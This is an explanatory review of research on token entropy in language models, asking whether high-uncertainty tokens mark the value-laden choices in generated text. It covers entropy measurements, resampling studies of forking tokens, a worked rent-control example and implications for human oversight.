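# Do high-uncertainty tokens mark the value-laden decision points in generated text?

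## What are token entropy and value-laden decision points?

A large language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it selects one. Token entropy is the usual measure of how spread out these probabilities are. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and higher when a dozen share it. In 2025 it became popular in research on how models learn to reason, because few positions have high entropy and those that do often look like places where the reasoning could have gone another way.

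Whether a text also takes its moral or political direction at those uncertain positions is a separate question, and it matters for oversight. A model that summarises a political dispute makes hundreds of small choices, some of which favour one party, and no human overseer can inspect them all. If the choices that matter fell mostly on uncertain positions, an overseer could find them with little extra computation, since entropy is calculated from probabilities the model already computes. Human writing seems similar, in that people pause at certain points in a sentence and psychologists use those pauses as clues to what a writer is doing.

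### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the model draws a word at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

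Behind each probability is a raw score. The model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. T = 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the top token, making the output predictable, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more likely.

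A model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary, but the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of only 20 tokens. Nobody can list all the texts a model might have written, which is one reason researchers look for a signal at single positions.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like any other text, and an early step such as "suppose x is even" becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Developers often train this reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more probable.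 *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if a solution's answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

RLVR works only where a program can check the output. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats it as a complement to training on human judgements, which subjective tasks still need. This limit matters here because much of the research on uncertain tokens concerns mathematics problems, and a program can't check a summary of a political dispute against an answer key.

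### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal belongs to one token. It is the negative logarithm of that token's probability:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a token with probability 1 has 0 bits. These values use the base-2 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, warns that "surprise" is a term of information theory here and implies nothing about a model's feelings.

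Entropy belongs to the whole distribution. It is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy is about 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats, for the four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Entropy is zero when one token is certain. With k possible tokens, its maximum is log₂ k bits, reached only when all k are equally likely.

Entropy is an average over the tokens that might come next, so it does not depend on which token the model then draws. An improbable token drawn at a low-entropy position still has high surprisal. A "high-entropy token" is shorthand for a token at a high-entropy position. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that the same word can have a quite different entropy elsewhere in the text.

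Token entropy measures uncertainty over tokens rather than meanings, so it can be too high or too low. Katz notes that a model may divide its probability among several surface forms of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", which overstates its uncertainty about the answer. Long words cause the opposite error. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, compared the entropy of a word's first token with an estimate for the whole word, based on 512 words sampled at each position. The first-token figure was consistently too low, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. Because much evaluative language consists of adjectives and nouns, first-token entropy may understate uncertainty more there.

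Temperature also affects entropy. At a single position, raising the temperature always raises entropy unless all the scores are equal; *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) gives this result for a family of measures that includes the one above. The same rule doesn't always hold for a whole sequence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a case in which raising the temperature at every step lowers the entropy of the complete text. This can happen when the higher temperature makes an early choice more likely to lead to a branch whose later tokens are nearly fixed. Entropy values are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used.

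### What makes a decision point value-laden

A value-laden decision point is a position in the text where the possible continuations differ in ways people judge better or worse on moral, political or similar grounds. "Decision" means only that the text could have continued differently, and doesn't imply that the model deliberates.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value more broadly, as any normative, rather than empirical, consideration that guides a model's response. Its opening example is a student asking for career advice, where any useful reply has to weigh money against fulfilment or the family's expectations. Such requests are common. In a sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from February 2025, the researchers classed 44% as subjective, meaning that the replies rested more on interpretation than on facts.

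Huang and colleagues' notion of a value is too broad here, though. They found helpfulness and professionalism most often, each in about 23% of the subjective conversations, and accuracy was also in the top ten. If helpfulness counts, almost every token in a competent answer serves some value, and there is no point in asking which tokens are value-laden. The definition used here is therefore restricted to moral, political and similar grounds. Huang and colleagues also assessed whole conversations, so their results do not show where in the text a value appears.

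Unlike a value-laden choice, a factual choice has a right answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a model that must name the capital of France and might write either "Paris" or "Madrid". Facts can have grave moral consequences, but people with opposed politics can still check an atlas and agree on which continuation is correct. The example also illustrates that token probabilities can track facts badly. "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" receive different scores although they state the same fact, so a model that consistently answers "Paris" can appear uncertain merely because it can phrase the answer in several ways.

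Reasoning also involves choices of method. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate planning tokens from execution tokens. Planning tokens belong to phrases that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". Execution tokens are all the others, such as those that add 5 to both sides of an equation. To find the planning phrases automatically, they grouped short phrases of similar meaning from successful solutions and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A change of method may well determine whether the final answer is right, but in a mathematics problem, choosing either method wrongs no one, so the choice is strategic but not value-laden.

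Wording is the hardest case. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes sentences that share their grammar and meaning and differ only by a synonym. A choice between such sentences should carry no value, but many apparent synonyms are loaded. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) has a category, connotation bias, for words that refer to the same thing with different overtones. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of a party that "pushed through a controversial overhaul of healthcare", where a plainer verb would have recorded the same outcome. Word order can also change the connotation. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this by swapping the two halves of a sentence about a speech that was well received and contained controversial claims, which leaves the facts the same. Checking the facts will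 therefore not separate neutral wording from loaded wording. A better test is whether somebody with a stake in the matter would object to one continuation and accept the other.

### A rent-control example

Suppose a model summarises a dispute over rent control, a law that limits what landlords may charge. The probabilities below are invented.

At position A, the model is describing a large block of flats and chooses among three synonyms for "large": "big" (0.40), "sizeable" (0.35) and "substantial" (0.25). At position B, after the words "the law would", it chooses "protect" or "restrict" with equal probability. The sentence then describes either the steep rent increases that tenants would avoid, if the model chose "protect", or the rents that owners could no longer charge, if it chose "restrict". Both sentences would be true. Position C is the start of the summary, where the model opens with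 the tenants' side with probability 0.99 and the landlords' side with probability 0.01.

The entropy at A is 0.40 × 1.32 + 0.35 × 1.51 + 0.25 × 2.00, or about 1.56 bits. The same formula gives the other figures.

| Position | What the model picks | Probabilities | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats | Value-laden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A synonym for "large" | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.08 | No |
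| B | "Protect" or "restrict" | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Yes |
| C | Whose side comes first | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Yes |

The most uncertain position is the one where no one cares which token is chosen. This is partly because a choice between two tokens can have at most 1 bit of entropy, however important the choice is, while a choice among three roughly equally likely adjectives has well over 1 bit. Temperature changes the entropies but not their order. At T = 2, the split at C becomes roughly 0.91 to 0.09 and its entropy rises to 0.44 bits. This is still well below B, which stays at 1 bit because its tokens' scores remain equal.

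C is a decision point even though the model almost always makes the same choice there, because the other opening is still available. In a million summaries, about 10,000 would begin with the landlords. The near-certainty makes C politically important. Over many summaries, the choice at C favours the tenants in 99 cases out of 100, while the even split at B favours each side about half the time. Phan and colleagues similarly observe that each instance of slanted framing may be defensible and that the bias shows only in aggregate.

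There is some evidence that the openings of responses tend to favor one side. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 contested questions to eight models and recorded which side the first argument in each response supported. On average, the first argument was libertarian rather than authoritarian in 62.5% of responses to social questions, and left-wing in 57.3% of responses to economic questions. All eight models leaned in these directions.

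Those percentages are shares of responses pooled over many topics, not token probabilities. A model could reach 62.5% by opening almost at random on every topic, which would make it uncertain at its opening. It could also reach 62.5% without that uncertainty, by always opening the same way on a given topic and favouring the libertarian side on most topics. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also measured emphasis in the text and left its effect on readers to later work. Their result makes the choice at C realistic, but the probability of 0.99 is still an assumption.

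### The hypothesis in four steps

The idea that uncertain tokens mark value-laden decision points sounds like a single claim. It is a chain of four, and any of them could fail:

1. Uncertain positions are where the text branches: a model restarted there will often write something different.
2. The branches lead to different outcomes and do not simply run back together.
3. The differences between those outcomes concern values.
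4. Attention should therefore go to the uncertain positions, whether in training, in human oversight or in the study of a model's internals.

Position A satisfies step 1 but fails step 2, since the summary continues in much the same way after "big" as after "sizeable". The choice between algebra and geometry in a proof may satisfy step 2, if only one route reaches the right answer, and still fail step 3. Position B plausibly satisfies the first three steps. Position C is value-laden but not uncertain, which is a problem for step 4 because a reviewer who read only the uncertain positions would check A and miss C.

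Step 2 is intuitively appealing, particularly when a model can act as well as write. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support system that handles the same message differently on different runs, asking a clarifying question in one and recommending escalation in another. They explain how a small difference in sampled tokens can grow into a different action. They offer this as an illustration and don't estimate how often it happens, and they distinguish variation in tokens from variation in outcomes.

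Much of the recent literature is less careful. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, define "decision points" as positions whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe the tokens with the highest average entropy as "pivotal decision points" and call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", a name that other researchers reserve for tokens whose replacement changes the outcome. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) associates moments of high entropy with "critical forks". Using these terms for high-entropy tokens takes step 2 for granted. It would also make A a decision point and exclude C. Whether entropy is measured in bits or nats, A and B both exceed the threshold of 0.672 that Wang, Yu and colleagues used to pick out the most uncertain fifth of positions, and C falls far below it. The first two teams also intervened on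 tokens in mathematics problems, and those experiments, unlike the definition, are evidence about step 2.

Other papers are more cautious about equating high entropy with a decision. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) says that high-entropy tokens often coincide with "candidate" decision points, which is about as much as entropy alone can justify. *ARES* (2025) requires a token both to exceed the 95th percentile of entropy and to belong to a fixed list of reasoning words, such as "but", "however" and "therefore", which was built with the help of a GPT model. If high entropy were enough to identify a decision, the list would be unnecessary. The list is also meant for finding turns in an argument, so it would probably include neither "protect" nor "restrict".

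## Where is a language model uncertain as it writes?

A language model is nearly certain of its next token most of the time. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by Wang and colleagues, is the source of the standard measurements and the 0.672-nat threshold. The measurements cover only competition mathematics, and the figures for stories and chat replies are quite different.

### Competition mathematics

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model wrote a long chain of thought for each problem at temperature 1, and the researchers computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy that low means the likelier token has a probability of about 99.9% or more. The researchers set their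 threshold at 0.672 nats because only 20% of positions had a higher entropy.

They averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times and listed the 100 highest and the 100 lowest. Many of the highest-entropy words connect one piece of reasoning to the next: "however", "wait" and "unless" signal a contrast, "thus" and "also" a continuation, and "because" and "since" a reason. "Suppose", "assume" and "define", which introduce assumptions or definitions, also rank high. The lowest-entropy tokens are word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. This makes sense, since hardly anything but "use" can follow "hypoten".

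Two other papers report much the same pattern. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher average entropy at words such as "first", "recall" and "thus" in mathematics solutions by an older Qwen model. *HTPO* (2026) found that logical connectors made up a larger share of the high-entropy tokens than of the low-entropy ones. This held for easy and hard problems and for correct and incorrect solutions, so uncertainty at a connector doesn't show whether the reasoning is going well.

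The word lists show which token the model drew but not what else it might have drawn. If the main alternative to "however" was "but", the choice resembles the one among synonyms at position A in the rent-control example. If the alternative was "therefore", the choice may reverse the argument. Average entropy can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### The temperature experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the uncertain positions matter for getting the right answer. Before drawing each token, their program computed the entropy. It drew the token at temperature T_high if the entropy exceeded 0.672, and at temperature T_low otherwise. In one series of runs they held T_low at 1 and varied T_high, and in the other they did the reverse. They then compared the average scores on the two AIME exams.

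Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions reduced the score much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the uncertain positions did little harm, and a moderate increase even helped, but raising it at the other positions could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that the high-entropy tokens act as forks, where the model needs randomness to follow different lines of reasoning.

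Part of this result follows from how temperature works, whether or not the tokens are forks. Lowering the temperature changes many tokens at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy but few at the other 80%, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token anyway.

Raising the sampling temperature has a similar problem. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy is only 0.15 nats. At a temperature of 2, each unsuitable token becomes slightly more likely, and together they reduce the top token's probability to about 9%. A model that samples this way at most positions will soon write gibberish, even if none of those positions offers a real choice about how to solve the task.

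The experiment is good evidence that accuracy depends on some randomness at the uncertain positions taken together, but weak evidence that a typical uncertain position is a fork. The researchers changed thousands of positions at once and never compared the continuations of a single one. A stronger control would have altered equal numbers of tokens in the two groups. The experiment also provides no evidence about values, because it measured only whether the final answer was correct.

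### Reinforcement learning keeps the same positions uncertain

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves most of these positions unchanged. Wang and colleagues used it to train a larger base model, Qwen3-14B, and had the trained model answer questions from six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran the base model over the same text and marked the most uncertain fifth of positions for each model. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Because the trained model wrote all the text, the comparison doesn't show where the base model would be uncertain in its own solutions.

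The amount of entropy changes more during training than its location does. In Wang and colleagues' run, entropy rose after training, especially at positions that were already uncertain. *UloRL* (2025) reports that entropy fell gradually during ordinary reinforcement learning in three models, but rose when the researchers excluded tokens that the model had already mastered in successful solutions. The training method probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Wang and colleagues used a looser limit on how far one update may raise a token's probability, and they credit this with the increase at uncertain positions.

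### Stories, news and essays

Outside mathematics, models are often much less certain. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares four kinds of task, using 100 prompts for each and 100 responses per prompt, all at temperature 1. It tests three models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The table shows the results converted to average entropy per token in nats, with the base model first.

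| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.16 | 1.27 → 0.57 | 1.52 → 0.15 |
| Coding | 0.52 → 0.21 | 1.15 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.04 |
| Sentence completion | 1.56 → 0.52 | 1.91 → 0.84 | 2.18 → 0.58 |
| Stories | 1.27 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.08 | 2.08 → 0.80 |

In stories, the average entropy for all three instruction-tuned models is above 0.672 nats, which only a fifth of positions exceeded in Wang and colleagues' mathematics sample. The comparison is imperfect because Cheng and colleagues switched off Qwen's long reasoning and counted only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which if anything makes their entropies too low. An average also doesn't show how many positions exceed the threshold. Still, an entropy of 0.672 nats is unusually high for a token in a mathematics solution but fairly ordinary in a story.

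*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 models with human writers, using short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each model received a story up to a certain sentence and wrote a continuation the same length as the story's next sentence. The same model was then used to measure the average surprisal of both versions. The human sentences had between 2.03 and 3.9 times the average surprisal of the model's own, depending on the model and the set of stories.

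It would be wrong to conclude that professional writers are two to four times as uncertain as models. Sui measured surprisal, which depends on the words on the page, and one finished sentence doesn't reveal what else its author considered. The scoring also favours the model. If p stands for the probabilities with which a writer would choose each next token and q for the model's, the average surprisal of the writer's text is

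H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the writer's entropy. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writer's, and it is zero only when the two match exactly, as they do for the model's own text. A human author would therefore score higher than the model even if both were equally undecided at every word.

Sui checked for this by having a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score continuations written by four other models. The ratio shrank to between 1.02 and 1.16. The human sentences still had the highest surprisal in both sets of stories, but most of the original gap disappeared.

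Sui's second measure, which was more robust, is how much the preceding story raises the probability of the next sentence. With the separate scorer, the *New Yorker* context raised the log probability of the human sentences by 1.31 nats per token and that of the models' sentences by 1.73 to 1.93, so the human sentences followed less predictably from the story. Sui treats this measure as the main evidence and the surprisal ratios as descriptive.

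*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support, because it estimates entropy from the words in large collections of text. Its estimates are about 0.57 to 0.62 per word for model output, 0.716 for written American English and 1.26 for speech. They are extrapolated from contexts of at most six words, so they don't account for how much more predictable a word becomes with longer context.

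The evidence is thinner for essays and news. Sui repeated the comparison with eight instruction-tuned models and found surprisal ratios of 3.07 for essays, 3.31 for news and 3.11 for creative writing. Each model again scored its own text, so these figures have the same problem described above. They still suggest the surprisal gap isn't limited to fiction.

There is almost no evidence on which kinds of words models are uncertain about outside mathematics. *Information from coincidences* (2026) sorts tokens by part of speech and finds that prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions are the most predictable and content words the least. If that holds more widely, uncertainty in ordinary prose falls mainly on content words, whereas in mathematics it falls on words like "however" and "because". But the result comes from a single passage of 40 tokens, and it measures agreement between several predictions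 rather than entropy. There seem to be no measurements by word type for advice, where many value-laden choices arise.

### What post-training does to entropy

Entropy falls after instruction tuning in every row of Cheng and colleagues' table. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effect of post-training with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy. This can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Post-training typically cut the branching factor two- to fivefold. At the start of a response the drop could be far larger, from about 12 to 1.2, which is a fall in entropy from 2.5 nats to 0.2.

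More than one stage of training lowers the branching factor. Yang and colleagues measured it on a story-writing task in two sizes of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) lowered it by 20.5%. In the larger model, preference optimisation had the greater effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

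Uncertainty falls most when a model writes as an assistant. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct hold conversations on open-ended topics. The median entropy in its own replies was 0.02 nats, and nearly all tokens were below 1 nat. The same model's median on ordinary web text was 1.74 nats.

A model's uncertainty also depends on who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave each of five models replies to the same 20 prompts, some written by that model and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies. For models of about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Using one model to find the uncertain positions in another model's text will therefore give inflated entropy values.

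They also found that post-training can settle the subject of a reply before the reply begins. They gave Llama eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every prompt, the instruction-tuned model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's. When the researchers forced a reply to open on a different topic, entropy rose in the rest of the reply. Choosing a food is hardly a moral matter, but the result shows that a model can commit to one of many reasonable answers without much uncertainty at any token. A search for high-entropy tokens would miss such a choice.

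### Does uncertainty rise or fall as a text goes on?

Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a response gets longer, in both base models and assistants. To test why, they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens. Entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued, which suggests that a model grows more certain as it builds on its own words. Unexpected information, such as a message that part of a plan has failed, can make entropy rise again.

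Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that base models' entropy rose steadily over generated passages of up to 1,024 tokens, while their average surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

Different sampling settings probably explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues let the models draw any token at temperature 1, including very unlikely ones, which make the text after them harder to predict. Yang and colleagues restricted each draw to the most likely tokens, which together held 90% of the probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey saw both patterns in a single base model, where entropy fell over time at low temperatures, stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 and rose at higher ones.

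### Positions A, B and C against the threshold

Only position B in the rent-control example is close to the threshold of 0.672 nats. If the model is evenly split between "protect" and "restrict", the entropy there is 0.69 nats, just 0.02 above the threshold. A choice between two tokens reaches the threshold only if the less likely token has a probability of about 40% or more. If the model wrote "protect" 65% of the time and "restrict" 35% of the time, the entropy would be 0.65 nats and B would fall below the threshold, though the choice would be just as value-laden.

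Raising the temperature can reverse that result. At a temperature of 2, the 65–35 split becomes roughly 58–42, its entropy rises to 0.68 nats, and B passes again. This isn't a practical way to make C pass, because C would need a temperature of about 11.

The uncertainty at each token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) compares four models on the same collections of text. In one collection of poems, Qwen3-8B's tokens average 4.16 characters and DCLM's average 3.75, so DCLM needs about 11% more tokens for the same poems. A different division can also move uncertainty from one token to the next. If the choice at B were between "protect" and "prohibit", and the tokeniser split both words after "pro", the first token would be certain and all 0.69 nats would fall on the second.

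Outsiders can't compute the exact entropy for many commercial models. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which makes entropy estimates slightly too low. This is one reason most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the models they used were well behind the frontier.

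A reviewer could avoid a fixed threshold by selecting the most uncertain fifth of positions in each text. Whether B was selected would then depend on how uncertain the other positions were. In a chat reply like Llama's, with a median of 0.02 nats, B's 0.69 would stand out. In a story by the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, it would be below the average of 0.82. None of these studies measured political summaries, so it is unclear which case is closer to the rent-control example. C would probably not be selected in either case, because it opens the response, where Yang and colleagues found that post-training removes the most uncertainty.

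## Which tokens change what the text goes on to say?

Entropy shows that a model might have written a different token, but not whether that token would have changed the rest of the text. Researchers can test this by resampling. They cut a text off after a chosen token and have the model finish it many times, then replace that token with another likely one and repeat. If the two sets of endings are much the same, the choice of token didn't matter. It would matter in the rent-control summary, for example, if "protect" usually led to a conclusion in favour of the law and "restrict" to one against it.

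One rerun isn't enough to show that a token changed how the text ends, because the later tokens are also chosen at random and one of them might have caused the difference.

### Forking Paths Analysis

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) develops a detailed version of this test, called Forking Paths Analysis. In the paper's opening example, a model must name the current British head of state and starts by stating the year. It goes on to name Queen Elizabeth if it writes "2021" and King Charles if it writes "2024".

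The model first generates a single answer, the base path, by picking the most likely token at every position. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They leave out less likely tokens because forcing an unlikely word into a story would change almost any story. The model then writes 30 continuations after each listed token, and a second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

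These answers give the outcome distribution at position t:

o(t) = Σ_w p(w) × Σ_s p(s | w) × R(w, s)

Here w is one of the listed tokens and s is a possible continuation after it. R is the final answer, written as a list with a 1 for the answer reached and a 0 for every other answer. The inner sum gives the distribution of answers after one token, and the outer sum averages these distributions, weighted by each token's probability. All the probabilities are conditional on the base path before position t.

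Suppose the model writes "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented). It then names the Queen with probability 0.90 after "2021" and 0.05 after "2024". Just before the model writes the year, the probability that the text will name the Queen is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. If the model writes "2021", that probability rises to 0.90.

In practice, the researchers also weight each of the 30 sampled continuations by its probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so the weighting counts their probability twice. A plain count of the answers would estimate the formula's value better.

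Change-point detection looks for jumps like the one from 0.56 to 0.90. For each position, Bigelow and colleagues compute the distance between the outcome distribution there and the one at the start of the text. A statistical model then fits straight lines to these distances and estimates whether they contain a sudden break. The researchers accept a change point only if the evidence favours a break by more than 9 to 1. The method can miss some forks because it tracks only the distance from the start. For example, if the distribution starts evenly split among three answers and later switches from almost entirely one answer to almost entirely another, the distance is the same before and after the switch.

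Survival analysis covers the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the alternatives that would have led to a very different outcome distribution. With two possible answers, "very different" means a shift of about 42 percentage points or more. The total, called the hazard, is the chance that a fresh draw at that position would pick one of those alternatives. In the example, the hazard is 0.4, the probability of "2024". The survival rate is the chance of reaching the end of the text without any such draw. Even a hazard of only 5% at each of 40 positions leaves a survival rate of just 13%.

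### Forks in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 texts from each of seven tasks. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote all of them, so the results describe a model much less capable than those of 2026.

| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point | Average survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
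| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve maths problems with a free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With only 30 texts per task, these shares are rough. An observed 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 50%.

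The 63% for LastLetter is also less impressive than it looks. In many of those texts, the final answer stayed uncertain until the model wrote it, so the change point fell on the answer itself, where a different token naturally gives a different answer. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end.

Some forks came much earlier. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. The model's final answer looked almost certain, although no single answer had been much more than 40% likely at the start of the text.

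Other forks fell on tokens that a reader wouldn't pick out. In a maths problem about electricity use, the model had written "weekly consumption" and could continue with an opening bracket or with "by". The most common final answer was $3,528 after the bracket and $504 after "by", but the correct answer was 21. The researchers also found a fork between "that" and "who". If small words and punctuation can redirect a text, a reviewer can't find the forks by looking for words that sound like decisions.

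The survival rates are low in every task, including CoinFlip, where no text had a change point. These results are compatible because one answer remained very likely throughout the text the model generated, but at many positions a less likely token would have led to a different answer. Across all the texts, the researchers found almost no correlation between the number of change points and the survival rate, so the two methods identify different forks.

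Only two of the 30 texts (7%) from StoryCloze, the task closest to ordinary writing, had a change point. Stories might fork less than solutions do, but the researchers recorded only which of the two permitted endings the model used, so a story could change its hero, setting and moral without the change counting as a fork.

### How much of the movement is noise?

With only 30 continuations, the estimate of an answer's probability has a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true probability is 50%. Estimates at two neighbouring positions with the same true probability will typically differ by about 10 points by chance, so on a graph it looks as if the probability shifts at every word.

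In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement is real, using 100 MMLU questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. They drew 200 continuations for each likely token, at every position for the first model and at the start of every sentence for the second. The dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions they drew 1,000 continuations.

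Most of the fluctuation was sampling noise. Such noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many continuations should halve the differences between repeated estimates. The measured differences shrank at almost exactly that rate. With hundreds of continuations, the curves became smooth. The outcome distribution stayed level or drifted slowly over long stretches, except at a few sharp forks where it changed suddenly, sometimes at a single token.

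In 2024, Bigelow and his earlier co-authors described the model's uncertainty as far more chaotic than its confident answers suggested. Much of that chaos was therefore probably noise. They also reported that their detector tended to find false change points when the distribution barely changed, and they adjusted its settings by hand to compensate. Their central claim still holds, because the sharp forks remained without the noise.

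Smooth curves also make the analysis cheaper. The 2024 method needed about a million tokens, or $2, for each text. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues first locate the sharp changes and then average neighbouring positions between them, since these measure nearly the same thing. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, averaging was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without it. They estimate an overall saving of about fifteenfold on the smooth stretches, or fourfold if the forks must be located as precisely as in the 2024 method.

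Averaging improved the estimates around moderate forks but made them slightly worse around the largest ones, where it would have been most useful. The largest forks are, however, the easiest to see in the raw data. Testing fewer positions is also risky because it can effectively miss a fork. Near forks, with 30 continuations, the share of probability assigned to the wrong answer rose from about 7% when the researchers tested every fourth token to 16% when they tested every sixteenth.

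The method's 90% uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. On the two questions used for development, they contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. Both models were small, all the questions were multiple-choice, and the continuations were short, with a limit of 400 tokens for Llama. Silico, an autonomous AI agent from the company Goodfire, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

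### Resampling whole sentences

A model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens per answer, so testing each one takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. An answer has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about the work that a sentence often expresses one proposition.

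They used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason, and chose ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. Calculation was the largest category, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and managing uncertainty (14.0%). Managing uncertainty includes expressing confusion and retracting an earlier step, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier".

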